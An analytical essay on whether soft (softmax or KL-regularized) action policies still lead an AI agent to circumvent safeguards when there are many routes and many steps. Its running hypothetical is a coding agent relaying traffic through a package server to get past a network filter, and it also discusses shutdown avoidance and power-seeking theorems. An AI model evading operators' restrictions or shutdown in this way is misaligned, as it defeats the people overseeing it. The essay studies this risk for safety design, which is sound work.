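# How small chances of circumvention add up in soft policies: many actions, many steps

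## Circumvention, soft policies and the claim that small chances add up

A soft policy chooses actions partly at random, giving every available action some probability and higher-scoring actions more. A maximizer, by contrast, always takes the highest-scoring action. The difference matters in AI safety because people who deploy an AI agent usually place restrictions on it, and the agent may find a *circumventing action*, which defeats, disables or gets around a restriction. A maximizer takes such an action whenever it scores best, even if only slightly. Under a soft policy, a slight advantage in score raises the action's probability only slightly. It is unclear whether this apparent protection lasts when there are many ways around the restriction and many occasions to use one.

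### One agent, one task, one restriction

Suppose a company asks a coding agent to repair a program that fails some of its tests. A network filter blocks all the agent's connections except those to an internal server that holds standard software packages. A fix for the bug is already on the internet. The agent can debug the program itself, or it can take the circumventing action of relaying its traffic through the package server to reach the internet and copy the fix.

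Here, an *action* is one command the agent issues. Its *utility* is the number the agent assigns to it, taking into account whatever the agent expects to follow. A *policy* is a rule that gives each action a probability in each situation. An *episode* runs from the first command until the agent hands the program back, and the *horizon* is the number of steps in an episode, with one action per step. In this example, the horizon is 1,000 steps.

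Suppose debugging has utility 1.0 and relaying has 1.1. The extra 0.1 is the value of the time saved, after accounting for the risk that the relay fails or someone notices. The utility gives no weight to respecting the filter as a rule, because the company put the restriction in the network instead. A maximizer relays with probability 1, and would do so even if relaying scored 1.001, because only the order of the scores affects its choice. If the company subtracted 0.2 for relaying, the maximizer would debug instead, but the penalty would cover only the routes that someone at the company thought of.

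A maximizer will also pursue a gain that comes only from an error in its scoring. Turner and Baker (2022), in *Don't design agents which exploit adversarial inputs*, argue that an agent which searches every possible plan for the highest score is also searching for errors in that scoring, because a badly overrated plan will outscore one that is merely good. If relaying scores 1.1 only because the agent's evaluation underestimates the problems a copied fix can cause, the maximizer will still relay.

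### Why search for a way out at all?

One response is that the problem starts before the agent chooses an action. The *Non-adversarial principle* entry on Arbital, an online reference work on AI alignment, proposes a design rule that an advanced AI and its operators should never come into conflict. It follows that nobody should run a computation that searches for ways to defeat their own safeguards. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *Do the safety properties of powerful AI systems need to be adversarially robust?* credits the point to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the field.

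Under this principle, the company should start by building a repair agent that would not try to reach the internet even without the filter, rather than by improving the filter. It should then install the filter anyway. Arbital compares the filter's role to that of the containment shell of a nuclear power plant, which engineers build even though the plant is not supposed to melt down. If the company instead plans for the agent to search for a way out and find none, it is relying on its staff having thought of every kind of route the search can reach. The search also wastes computing power even if it fails.

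According to the entry, the implementation is a major open problem. A general search for ways to complete a task includes, by default, a search for ways to remove obstacles to completing it. The repair agent therefore needs no motive for attacking the filter beyond finding a fast way to get the tests to pass.

People disagree about how strongly an agent will lean toward such discoveries. One participant in the LessWrong thread describes an agent with three trained networks, in which one proposes actions, another predicts their results, and the third scores those results. The participant argues that a tree search using these networks is in effect a search for situations that the scoring network overrates. An objector replies that a sensible agent plans by habits that have worked before and has no particular reason to pursue thoughts about loopholes. The objector would accept that the agent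 could push toward loopholes in its values, but not that it will.

Under a soft policy, this dispute becomes a question of how likely the agent is to relay. The policy does not satisfy the non-adversarial principle, because relaying is still an option with a score. It changes only how often the agent acts on that score, so it is a fallback in Arbital's sense, though a valuable one if it worked.

### Softmax, temperature and the base policy

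The most familiar soft policy is the *softmax policy*, which makes an action's probability proportional to the exponential of its utility divided by a *temperature* T:

π(a) = exp(U(a)/T) / Σ exp(U(b)/T)

The sum runs over all available actions b and makes the probabilities add to one. With two actions, only the difference in utility matters, so the odds of relaying against debugging are exp(0.1/T). The higher the temperature T, the larger the difference must be to have much effect on the choice. At T = 1, the odds are about 1.105 to 1, and the agent relays 52.5% of the time. As T falls toward zero, the agent becomes a maximizer, and as T rises, the probability of relaying approaches 50%.

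A slight gain in utility therefore raises the probability of relaying only slightly, from 50% to 52.5%, but 50% was already alarming. Nothing in the formula marks debugging as ordinary and relaying as strange. The softmax policy also often relays when relaying has the lower utility. If relaying had a utility of 0.9, a maximizer would never relay, while the softmax policy at T = 1 would still do so 47.5% of the time. The maximizer is therefore safer when circumvention has lower utility for the agent than the alternative.

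Intuitions from cases where softness means hedging can mislead when an agent instead picks its actions at random. In *We can do better than argmax*, Gavin and Jan recommend a kind of softmax for charitable priorities, which spreads resources over several options according to confidence. A donor who puts 1% of a budget into a poor option loses at most that 1%. But an agent that gives relaying a 1% probability will, on average, relay in full one time in a hundred.

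What the softmax formula lacks, a *base policy* supplies. This is a reference distribution over actions, written π₀, such as the behaviour of a language model before further training, or an imitation of how human programmers work. The designer then looks for the policy that maximizes expected utility minus T times the *KL divergence* from the base policy, a measure of how far one distribution departs from another:

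KL(π‖π₀) = Σ π(a) log(π(a)/π₀(a))

The divergence is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π gives substantial probability to actions that π₀ almost never takes.

*On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) gives the standard solution in a few lines. Differentiate the objective with respect to π(a), with a Lagrange multiplier to keep the probabilities summing to one, and set the result to zero. This gives log π(a) = log π₀(a) + U(a)/T + a constant, and therefore

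π(a) = π₀(a) exp(U(a)/T) / Z

where Z is again the sum that normalizes the probabilities. The optimal policy is the base policy, tilted exponentially toward utility. If the base policy treats all actions alike, π₀ cancels and the softmax formula is what remains.

Now let the base policy relay once in a thousand steps. The gain is still 0.1.

| Temperature | Softmax policy: chance of relaying | KL-regularized policy: chance of relaying | KL divergence of the regularized policy from its base (nats) |
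|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 52.5% | 0.11% | 0.000005 |
| 0.1 | 73.1% | 0.27% | 0.001 |
| 0.02 | 99.3% | 12.9% | 0.51 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 95.7% | 6.43 |

At the higher temperatures, the base policy provides nearly all of the protection, and the gain has little effect. At T = 0.01, the same gain multiplies the odds of relaying by about 22,000, far more than enough to overcome base odds of 999 to 1 against. With those base odds, the two actions become equally likely when the gain is about 6.9 times the temperature. Whether a gain is "slight" therefore depends on the temperature and the base policy as well as the utilities.

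Penalties of this kind are common in practice. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) describes their use in reinforcement learning from human feedback, where developers train a language model against a learned score of human approval and penalize its divergence from the model they started with. Developers often adjust the penalty's multiplier, which corresponds to T, during training to keep the divergence near a target. The temperature then depends on that target, and a larger possible gain does not automatically lead to a larger divergence.

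*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) points out that whatever is impossible under the base policy stays impossible under any policy at a finite KL divergence from it. The formula multiplies the base probability by an exponential, so a base probability of zero stays zero. The paper contrasts this with total variation distance, which for two actions is the amount of probability that moves from one to the other. Under a total variation limit of 0.05, the repair agent would shift the full 0.05 onto relaying, even if the base policy never relayed. KL regularization protects better than that, but its best guarantee requires a base probability of exactly zero. A base policy that imitates human programmers won't meet that requirement, because programmers do sometimes get around network filters.

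### Do arguments about argmax survive the change to softmax?

Much of the writing on AI risk assumes that an AI follows the maximizer's rule, known in mathematics as "argmax". In the comments on Turner and Baker's essay, two readers disputed how much depends on that assumption. One of them appears to be Wei Dai, a longtime writer on decision theory and AI safety, judging by a cross-reference elsewhere in the thread. He had begun by remarking that an AI that doesn't argmax would lose a fair fight against one that does.

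The other reader answered that nobody will build useful general AI on argmax. Estimates of the distant future are uncertain, the uncertainty compounds with time, and an agent that maximizes over these estimates selects for noise. On this view, handling the uncertainty correctly leads to something like softmax, so the standard arguments rest on a misunderstanding.

Dai asked which arguments fail. If an AI with a flawed utility function is ordered to shut down and estimates that staying on is vastly better, softmax gives staying on a probability near 1, so the outcome is the same as under argmax. His opponent replied that the target was a narrower argument, in which a small flaw in the utility function grows into disaster as the agent plans further ahead. The opponent argued that, because uncertainty compounds, plans for the far future converge on "empowerment" (roughly, keeping control over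 what happens next) whatever the utility function contains, so small flaws stop mattering. Dai answered that he still could not see why the argument would fail if "softmax" replaced "argmax" throughout.

Dai is right about the shutdown case. When one of two options has an advantage of ten times the temperature, a softmax policy chooses it with probability 0.99995. The point about noise is stronger, but softmax at a fixed temperature does not remove the problem. If the agent's estimate of an action's utility has a normally distributed error with standard deviation s, the exponential inflates that action's weight by an average factor of exp(s²/2T²), which is about 7.4 when s is twice the temperature T. A designer could keep this factor small by raising the temperature along with the uncertainty, and perhaps the softmax advocate had this in mind. The appeal to empowerment seems to help least,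 because an agent that tends to keep its options open, whatever its goals, always has a reason to get rid of a network filter.

In another exchange under the same essay, a commenter derived the KL-regularized policy and concluded that sampling from a tilted distribution is basically argmax with a penalty for departing from the base policy. Others objected with an example. If a language model is asked for a 600-token essay in praise of a company, ordinary sampling gives a readable essay, whereas a search for the single highest-scoring text would tend to give the word "good" repeated to the end. The resulting correction was that a KL-regularized agent does maximize something, but over whole distributions rather than single outputs. It keeps the variety of its base policy, including unwanted outputs.

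In Dai's example, the advantage is so huge that it decides the matter in a single choice. His opponent was thinking of small flaws that never come to affect the outcome. Neither considered the case in between, where the advantage is too small to decide any single choice but the agent encounters it repeatedly.

### The argument in premises

For that case the argument runs as follows.

1. At each step, every circumventing action open to the agent has a positive probability.
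2. At a typical step, many such actions are open.
3. The episode has many steps.
4. The small chances do not cancel or vanish: they add up over actions, and they do not die away over steps.
5. So the agent will probably take at least one circumventing action before the episode ends.

Premises 1 and 2 concern the *per-step rate*, which is the probability of a circumventing action at a step, given that none has occurred before it. The conclusion concerns the *total probability*, which is the probability of at least one such action in the whole episode.

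Premise 1 holds for any softmax policy with finite utilities, and for a KL-regularized policy wherever the base probability is above zero. But a positive chance can be as small as one in a trillion. The main evidence for how large the chances are in real systems is the behavior of long-running AI agents in 2025 and 2026.

Counting actions raises a problem for Premise 2. The repair agent may have fifty ways past the filter, but it may also have five thousand ordinary debugging commands, and the normalizing sum includes both. It is also unclear how to count the ways past the filter. If the agent can relay through any of ten ports on the package server, a softmax policy that lists each port as a separate action gives relaying more probability than one that lists relaying once, even though the server is the same.

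Premise 3 is true of many tasks, but a longer task may increase the gain from circumvention as well as the number of opportunities for it. For example, an outside connection that the agent opens at step 10 is useful for the remaining 990 steps. If the gain does grow with the length of the task, the fixed value of 0.1 is too low.

Premise 4 is the most open to challenge. An agent that has declined to relay two hundred times may simply not relay, in which case the later steps add little to the total chance. A developer can also try to make the premise false by setting a *KL budget*, which caps the divergence from the base policy either at each step or over the whole episode. A cap on each step still allows a small departure at all 1,000 of them, whereas under an episode cap all the steps share one allowance.

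## Many ways around a safeguard at a single step

So far the repair agent has had one way past the network filter and one ordinary alternative, but in practice it may have many of each. Suppose that at some step it has N circumventing actions, each with utility u₁, and M *permitted actions*, which comply with the restriction, each with utility u₀. The difference d = u₁ − u₀ is positive if circumventing actions have higher utility than permitted ones and negative if they have lower utility.

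### The odds formula

Under a softmax policy at temperature T, the N circumventing actions together weigh N exp(u₁/T), and the M permitted ones M exp(u₀/T). Both totals have the same normalizing sum beneath them, so it cancels when one divides the first by the second:

odds of circumvention = (N/M) exp(d/T)

The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

With T = 1, M = 100 permitted actions and the earlier gain of 0.1, the odds of choosing a single circumventing action are 1.105 to 100, a probability of 1.1%. A maximizer would circumvent the filter with certainty. The softmax policy is about ninety times less likely to do so, mainly because the permitted actions outnumber the circumventing one. An agent that picked uniformly at random among the 101 actions would circumvent the filter 0.99% of the time. This protection shrinks as the number of circumventing actions grows. With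 a hundred of them at the same gain, the odds are 1.105 to 1 and the agent circumvents the filter 52.5% of the time.

Each of the hundred ways around the filter now has a probability of about 0.5%, lower than the single one had, because they also compete with one another. *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* (Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues, 2024) proves more generally that if the scores stay within fixed bounds and the temperature is fixed, the probability of every item falls in proportion to 1/n as the number of items n grows. The paper studies the attention mechanism inside language models, which uses the same function. A monitor that raised an alarm only when an individual action became too probable would therefore be less likely to raise one as the number of ways around the filter grew.

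### What a large number of options is worth

It helps to express the number of options in units of utility. Since N = exp(ln N),

N exp(u/T) = exp((u + T ln N)/T)

so N equally good options weigh as much as one option that is better by T ln N. At T = 1, a hundred ways past the filter are worth an extra 4.6 on a single way, and ten thousand are worth 9.2. Beside these numbers a gain of 0.1 hardly matters. At T = 0.01 the same hundred ways are worth only 0.046, and the gain matters more than the count.

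The rule is familiar to people who model travellers' choices. *Choice Models with Aggregate Choices*, a guide to such models, derives it for the case where the modeller sees which zone somebody chose but not which alternative within it. A zone with N equally good alternatives enters the model as one alternative with ln N added to its utility.

*On the Properties of the Softmax Function with Application in Game Theory* (2017) gives another description of softmax, which offers one explanation for the logarithm. If an agent adds a random disturbance to each option's utility, drawn from a particular bell-like distribution with a long upper tail, and takes the option with the highest result, its choice probabilities are the softmax ones. The agent is then a maximizer with noisy scores, and with N ways past the filter there are N chances for the noise to put one of them on top. The chance that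 a single disturbance stays below c is exp(−exp(−c/T − γ)), where γ is a constant. The chance that all N stay below c is that expression to the power N. This puts a factor of N in front of the inner exponential, which is the same as moving the whole distribution up by T ln N. Raising the expression to the power N assumes that the disturbances are independent, which is doubtful for ten ports on the same server. Whether those ports are ten actions or one is a separate question.

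The options will seldom all have the same utility. In general, the group's worth is the log-sum-exp of its utilities, T ln Σ exp(U/T), summed over the group. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) bounds this quantity between the group's best utility and that utility plus T ln N. A group of N unequal options therefore has the same total weight as fewer than N copies of its best option. Suppose one of the hundred ways past the filter gains 0.1 and the other 99 lose 3. At T = 1, their total weight equals that of about five and a half copies of the best one, and the agent circumvents the filter 5.7% of the time. That is about five times the rate for the best way alone, but far below the 52.5% rate when all hundred gain 0.1.

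### Gain and loss respond to temperature in opposite ways

Now suppose that circumvention loses 5, perhaps because the agent expects somebody to notice. At T = 1 with a hundred permitted actions, one such action has a probability of about 0.007%. Ten thousand of them have a combined probability of 40%, even though the agent knows that none is worth taking.

The table shows how these cases change with temperature, always with a hundred permitted actions.

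| Temperature | 1 action, gain 0.1 | 100 actions, gain 0.1 | 1 action, loss 5 | 10,000 actions, loss 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (maximizer) | 100% | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.1 | 2.6% | 73.1% | practically 0% | practically 0% |
| 1 | 1.1% | 52.5% | 0.007% | 40.3% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 50.2% | 0.6% | 98.4% |
| Very high | 0.99% | 50% | 0.99% | 99.0% |

As the temperature rises, exp(d/T) approaches 1 and the probability approaches N/(N+M), the share of circumventing actions among all the actions. Where circumvention gains, raising the temperature lowers the probability, but never below that share, which is 50% with a hundred actions of each kind. A maximizer would never circumvent the safeguard in the last two columns, but where circumvention loses, raising the temperature increases the probability toward the same share.

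Early language models gave a harmless example of many improbable bad options adding up. In *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019) sampled 5,000 passages from GPT-2, which writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time from a vocabulary of tens of thousands. When they sampled straight from the model's probabilities, the text became incoherent. One continuation of a news story about unicorns in the Andes described "cattle called Bolivian Cavalleros". The researchers attributed the incoherence to tens of thousands of candidate tokens that were each improbable but together received too much probability. Lowering the temperature reduced the problem but made the text more repetitive, and they preferred to cut off the tail of improbable tokens altogether. Choosing an odd word is very different from circumventing a safeguard, and GPT-2's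 tail was partly an error of learning, since the model gave bad tokens more probability than human writers do. But the small probabilities add up in the same way as in the last column.

*Random Policy Valuation is Enough for LLM Reasoning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) gives a bound on how often a softmax policy picks a worthless action. If N actions are worth nothing and at least one is worth Q, the probability is at most N/(N + exp(Q/T)), where T is the temperature. When Q is five times the temperature, as few as 148 worthless actions raise that limit to about one half. If there is only one good action, reducing the probability of picking a worthless one requires adding other good actions or having a larger Q relative to T.

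Adjusting the temperature can limit circumvention only so far when an agent has both good and bad ways around the safeguard at the same step. Veličković and colleagues propose an adaptive temperature that keeps the softmax sharp in attention. Here, a temperature that fell in proportion to 1/ln N would hold T ln N constant however many bad options appeared, but lowering the temperature also makes the agent more likely to take a good route. Suppose that one circumventing action gains 1, ten thousand others lose 5, and a hundred actions are permitted. At T = 1 the agent circumvents the safeguard 41% of the time, nearly always by a bad route. At T = 0.2 it does so 60% of the time, nearly always by the good one. The probability is lowest at about T = 0.55, where it is just under 7%.

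### When the gain is large

The count enters the odds formula directly, while the gain enters through an exponential, so a large enough gain overwhelms any realistic number of permitted actions. *NeuroSymActive* (2026), which uses a softened search to answer questions from a database, includes a lemma that makes this exact. If the best of n options leads the next best by a gap g, its softmax probability is at least

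1 / (1 + (n − 1) exp(−g/T))

If one circumventing action is valued above a hundred equally good permitted actions, a gap of 9.2 temperatures makes the probability of circumvention at least 99%. With ten thousand permitted actions, the required gap rises only to 13.8 temperatures. With a hundred equally good ways to circumvent and a hundred permitted actions, a gap of 4.6 temperatures is enough for 99%, because having a hundred ways instead of one reduces the required gap by 4.6 temperatures.

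Wei Dai's shutdown example therefore remains a problem for the softmax advocate even when there are additional options. They shift the point at which softmax and argmax converge by only the logarithm of their number.

### Larger sets of options and retargetable agents

A theorem in Turner and Tadepalli's *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022) is the closest result in the literature to a general claim that, whatever the utilities are, an agent with many more ways to circumvent than to comply will tend to circumvent. Their main example is the video game Pac-Man, simplified to three possible endings. Pac-Man can go left, where a ghost kills him, or right, where he can end up with a cherry or an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to the three endings, and in four of them the best ending is a fruit. For each assignment in which death is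 best, swapping death's utility with either fruit's gives an assignment in which staying alive is best.

The general version covers any procedure for choosing between two sets of outcomes, A and B. The procedure is *retargetable* from A to B if reordering the utilities can switch it from favouring A to favouring B. It is n-fold retargetable if, for every utility function that makes it favour A, there are n reorderings of that function that make it favour B, and no two starting functions lead to the same result. By the theorem, at least n times as many reorderings then make the procedure favour B as make it favour A, so B gets at least as much probability as A in at least n/(n+1) of all reorderings. Many ordinary ways of choosing satisfy the condition if B contains n copies of A, meaning roughly that B is n times as large and has the right structure.

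Softmax choice, which Turner and Tadepalli call Boltzmann-rational, is one of them. It qualifies because it responds only to the outcomes' utilities, so swapping the utilities of the ghost and the cherry also swaps their probabilities. An agent that takes the *lowest*-scoring outcome also qualifies, as does one that picks at random among all outcomes scoring above a threshold.

The theorem also covers *quantilizers* whose base policy treats all options alike. A quantilizer samples from the best-scoring fraction q of its base policy's choices. In the example with ten thousand ways to lose 5, a quantilizer with such a base policy and a q of 1% samples from the best 101 of its 10,100 options. A hundred of those 101 are permitted, so it circumvents the safeguard about 1% of the time. At a q of 10%, it samples from the best 1,010 and circumvents the safeguard 90% of the time. These rates would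 be the same if the loss were 500, because only the ranking matters. A base policy that seldom circumvents would change the result, but the theorem does not cover that case.

For the repair agent with ten thousand circumventing outcomes and a hundred permitted ones, the theorem gives n = 100, so at least 100 in every 101 reorderings of its utilities make circumvention at least as likely as compliance. But with a loss of 5 at T = 1, its actual utilities are among the minority that favour compliance, by 60% to 40%. At T = 0.5 the chance of circumvention drops to about 0.5%. Turner and Tadepalli's figures for Pac-Man also vary with the order of the utilities. At T = 1, the two fruits together get a probability of at least 0.993 in four of the six orders and 0.007 in the other two. The fruits' average probability over all six orders is exactly two thirds at any temperature, since every ending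 takes every utility equally often. N/(N+M) is therefore also the average over utility functions, but the probability for a particular agent can lie almost anywhere.

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) makes this point against a related, earlier theorem that Turner and other colleagues proved in 2021 for agents that choose optimally. A man who can help an old lady across the street or rob her may value the two outcomes at 1 and −100. Reordering these values would make him a robber, but it does not follow that he could easily have been one. Adding blackmail and murder to his options creates many more reorderings that favour crime but does little to make him a criminal.

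This seems right as a claim about how agents come by their values. Training does not assign utilities by shuffling them, and anyone who thinks it comes close enough to shuffling has to argue for that separately. For a softmax agent with fixed values, however, the number of bad options does make some difference, because each one adds to the chance of a bad choice. The man in the example is unlikely to rob the lady because the loss is so large. If he chose by softmax at T = 1, there would have to be about 7 × 10⁴³ ways of robbing her for robbery to be as likely as one way of helping her. If the loss were 5, it would take 148.

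Thorstad also asks what would happen if designers enlarged the harmless set. The 2021 theorem suggests that agents avoid shutdown because it is a single state from which nothing else follows. If designers replaced it with "Dreamland", a large network of states in which the agent counts sheep, the same counting would imply that most agents go to Dreamland. Either the danger is that easy to fix, or a sensible agent would see that all the dreams are much alike, in which case counting states was always a poor guide to what agents do. Adding harmless options has a similar effect in the odds formula. If the repair agent had a million additional commands that do nothing, and each scored as well as debugging, the chance of it taking one of a hundred ways past the filter, each with a gain of 0.1, would drop from 52.5% to about 0.01%, but the agent would also spend almost all its time doing nothing.

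Some theorists want to keep part of the conclusion without the counting. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) grants that the power-seeking theorems make substantial assumptions about the situations an agent faces, and argues that such results predict an agent's behaviour better the more it can expect opportunities for absolute or near-absolute power. Getting past a network filter usually gives an agent much less power than that. For the repair agent, then, the theorem is a reason to worry about utilities that nobody has checked, but it can't replace an estimate of d.

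### How many of the ways would work?

Ten thousand seems like too many ways past a network filter. Most attempts would fail because, for example, the port is closed, the password is wrong, or the exploit is for another version of the software. Others require tools that the agent lacks. A critic could reasonably say that N should count only the options that would succeed, and that this number is often small or zero.

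The formula already accounts for part of the objection, because a route that the agent knows to be hopeless has a low utility and adds little to the log-sum-exp. But a route that the agent wrongly expects to work gets the probability of a promising action and then fails. If only five in a hundred of the attractive routes work, and the agent can't tell which, it still makes an attempt 52.5% of the time but gets past the filter only 2.6% of the time. The failed attempts remain in the normalizing sum, where they count against circumvention.

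The critic can go further, because an agent has to be competent before anyone will use it, and useless commands vastly outnumber useful ones. Suppose that a million useless commands and a hundred useful ones are available, and that the company tolerates an agent that runs about one useless command for every hundred useful ones. Then the useless commands must score at least 13.8 temperatures below the useful ones. If circumventing actions score as badly, ten thousand of them would have a combined probability of about 0.01%. The 40% in the table therefore applies to an agent that takes a bad action two times in five, which would be useless as a programmer whether or not it got past the filter.

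This seems to me the best reply to the argument from sheer numbers, and it largely rules out clumsy circumvention at a single step. It doesn't apply to routes that score close to ordinary work, which are the ones N must include. An agent can be an excellent programmer and still have several good ways of reaching the internet, and its skill at debugging doesn't make those less likely.

The number of ways around a safeguard also depends on the agent's skill. Turner and Tadepalli illustrate this with Montezuma's Revenge, a game in which the player must get through a series of deadly rooms. Far more outcomes lie outside the first room than inside it, so an agent that could reach any of them would leave the room under most reward functions. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never finds the way out, and no reordering of its rewards makes it leave. Reordering the rewards probably can make Go-Explore,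 a later algorithm that explores much better, leave the room. The outcomes outside the room don't count as options for DQN because it can't reach them, just as a way past the filter doesn't count if the repair agent could never carry it out.

Choosing actions at random differs from choosing results at random. Turner and Tadepalli compare this to the difference between turning a steering wheel randomly and driving to a randomly chosen destination. An agent that applies softmax to single keystrokes will rarely complete a ten-step exploit by chance, but one that applies it to complete plans, each of which it can execute, may choose the exploit as readily as any other plan with the same score.

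The count can also matter at temperatures near zero if the policy chooses among complete plans. *A Theoretical Connection Between Statistical Physics and Reinforcement Learning* (2019) derives a policy from a sum over whole sequences of actions. If two first moves lead to equally good results but one begins twice as many optimal sequences, this policy chooses that move twice as often, whereas an ordinary softmax over the two moves would choose them equally often. If an outside connection gave the repair agent many equally good ways to finish the job, the agent would be more likely to use it for that reason alone. A more skilful agent can execute more such plans, so the effective N is likely to rise as agents improve, even if the filter doesn't change.

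## What counts as one action

The repair agent types its commands into a shell, which ignores anything after a # sign. The agent can add "# 1", "# 2", and so on up to "# 1000" to the end of its relay command, and all 1,000 versions open the same connection through the same server. Suppose the agent's options are these 1,000 versions and 100 debugging commands. At a temperature of 1 and a gain of 0.1, the odds formula with counts gives odds of 1,105 to 100 for the relay command, so the agent gets around the filter 91.7% of the time. If the relay command is listed only once, the agent gets around the filter 1.1% of the time.

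Numbering the debugging commands instead, with a thousand versions of each, lowers the chance of relaying to about 0.001%. Numbering every command on the list leaves it at 1.1%, because N and M grow by the same factor. The number of circumventing actions therefore depends partly on how somebody drew up the list, and a large number doesn't imply that circumvention is likely unless there is some reason to draw up the list that way.

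An agent that samples by softmax from the long list really will relay 91.7% of the time, but that figure no longer reflects the number of ways through the filter, which is still one.

### Luce's axiom and the second bus

Students of human choice met this problem in the late 1950s, when the mathematical psychologist Duncan Luce proposed an axiom for choices that vary from one occasion to the next. Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues (2021), in *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality*, state it as follows. If B is part of a larger set of options A, and a is in B, then

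P(a, A) = P(a, B) × P(B, A)

The probability of choosing a from A is the probability that the choice from A is in B, times the probability of choosing a from B. When every option has a positive probability, this is equivalent to requiring that the odds between any two options stay the same whatever else is available. Economists call this the independence of irrelevant alternatives.

The softmax formula follows quickly. Pick any option r as a reference, and let w(a) be the odds of a against r. In any set that includes r, the probability of a is w(a) times the probability of r. The probabilities add to one, so

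P(a, A) = w(a) / Σ w(b)

and writing w(a) as exp(U(a)/T) gives softmax. Any rule that obeys the axiom and gives every option some chance is therefore a softmax over some set of scores. Luce himself, in a 1977 retrospective that Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues quote, valued the axiom as "a canon of probabilistic rationality".

The economist Gérard Debreu objected to Luce's axiom in 1960, with an example about a Debussy quartet and one Beethoven symphony under two different conductors. The usual version, which Rodríguez gives in lecture notes on statistical models, has a train, a red bus and a blue bus. Suppose that half of all travellers take the train and half take the red bus, and the bus company then adds a blue bus that differs only in colour. One would expect the train to keep its half and the buses to share the rest. Under Luce's axiom, however, the odds of the train against the red bus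 must stay at one to one. Since the blue bus is as good as the red one, each of the three gets a third, and the train loses a sixth of all travellers.

Replacing the exponential in softmax with another function of the utilities would leave the repair agent with the same problem. *Quantal Choice Analysis* (McFadden, 1976) shows why with an example of a pony and two bicycles that differ only in colour and trim. People are evenly split between the pony and either bicycle, and they treat the bicycles as equivalent, so the pony should keep its half when both bicycles are on offer. A formula that depends only on how good each option is on average can't produce this result, because it doesn't account for two of the options being nearly the same.

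According to a tribute on Decision Science News, Luce intentionally left similarity out of his axiom to find out what a very simple theory would imply.

The second bus is evidence against the theory as an account of how travellers choose. An AI agent programmed to sample by softmax satisfies the axiom by construction, so the example is instead a reason to question the list of options the programmer supplied.

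### Grouping similar options

One repair starts by viewing softmax as adding noise to each option's score and picking the highest. If the noise is independent, 1,000 versions of a relay command get 1,000 chances of a lucky draw. McFadden describes a model in which most of the randomness is in people's tastes for the options' attributes instead. Somebody who happens to prefer machines to animals that day prefers both bicycles to the pony. If all 1,000 relay commands share the same noise, they get only one chance of a lucky draw between them. McFadden thought this approach had the greatest potential, although in 1976 it was impractical to compute for more than four options.

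*Nested logit* is a cheaper repair. The modeller sorts the options into groups and gives each group the weight

(Σ exp(U/λT))^λ

where λ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how far the members count separately. For N equally good options the weight is N^λ exp(u/T). At λ = 1 this is plain softmax, and as λ approaches zero the whole group counts as one option. With λ = 0.5, the 1,000 relay commands weigh as much as about 32, and the agent relays 26% of the time. But a single λ covers the whole group. If somebody adds a really different route to the group, the model treats it as no more different from the numbered commands than they are from one another.

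*Random Choice as Behavioral Optimization* (Gul, Natenzon and Pesendorfer, 2014) proposes the *attribute rule*, under which a person first chooses an attribute and then an option that has it. If travelling by bus has value 3 and travelling by train has value 2, passengers choose the train 40% of the time, whether there is one bus or three. The paper defines two sets of options as duplicates if replacing one with the other leaves the probability of choosing any other option unchanged. Whether two buses of different colours are duplicates therefore depends on whether the passenger cares about colour. Likewise, two ports on the package server may be interchangeable to the repair agent but not to the company, if the company monitors only one of them.

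Options can also partly overlap. In another of their examples, one airline flies to two destinations, two others fly to one each, and the traveller cares only about the destination. The first airline gets three quarters of the choices against either rival alone. Luce's axiom would give it three fifths against both rivals together, but the attribute rule gives it one half, because the two small airlines together serve the same destinations as the large one. Counting actions would be just as awkward if one connection through the filter served two purposes and other routes served one each.

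Bobu, Scobee and colleagues (2020), in *LESS is More*, extend the idea to options that vary continuously. They work on robots that have to predict how people will move, for which the usual model is a softmax over whole trajectories. Their alternative divides each trajectory's weight by its total similarity to all the available trajectories, itself included:

P(a) ∝ exp(U(a)/T) / Σ s(a, b)

The similarity s between two trajectories decreases with their distance in the features that matter to the person. For 1,000 exact copies of a trajectory, the divisor is 1,000 times as large as for one, so the copies together have the same weight as a single trajectory.

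They tested the model on people recruited online, who chose a path around an obstacle on a grid. When there was one good path on each side, 47.5% went left. Other participants saw the same grid with two more good paths on the right. Softmax predicted that the share going left would drop to 23%, while the similarity-weighted model predicted no change. The actual share was 41%, which was significantly different statistically from the softmax prediction but not from the similarity-weighted model's. However, only 37 people saw the grid with the extra paths, so the study is stronger evidence against counting each path separately than for ignoring the extra paths.

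A similarity correction can backfire with the repair agent. It merges the 1,000 relay commands into one, but the hundred debugging commands may also be much alike. If the correction merges those too, the agent effectively chooses between debugging and relaying, and relays 52.5% of the time instead of 1.1%. More generally, weighting by similarity favours options that are unlike the others, and a route around a safeguard may well be one.

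### Dividing the base probability

A KL-regularized policy can avoid the problem without a measure of similarity. Its formula is the softmax formula with each option's weight multiplied by its base probability. Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues discuss an economics version, a logit model in which an option's weight is exp(u/λ + α), where λ is the noise level and α is a bias specific to that option. The two formulas are the same if λ is the temperature and α is the logarithm of the base probability. In one interpretation they mention, α represents what someone believed about the options before investigating them, and λ is the price of a unit of information.

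Let C be the set of circumventing actions and P the set of permitted ones. Adding up π₀(a) exp(U(a)/T) over each set and dividing one sum by the other removes the normalizing constant Z. Each sum equals the base probability of its set times an average of exp(U/T) over that set, so

odds of circumvention = [π₀(C)/π₀(P)] × [average of exp(U/T) over C] / [average of exp(U/T) over P]

where both averages weight each action by its base probability. The number of actions has disappeared. If the base policy treats all actions alike, the first factor is N/M and the earlier formula returns, so that formula is the special case in which somebody has already decided that every entry on the list deserves an equal share.

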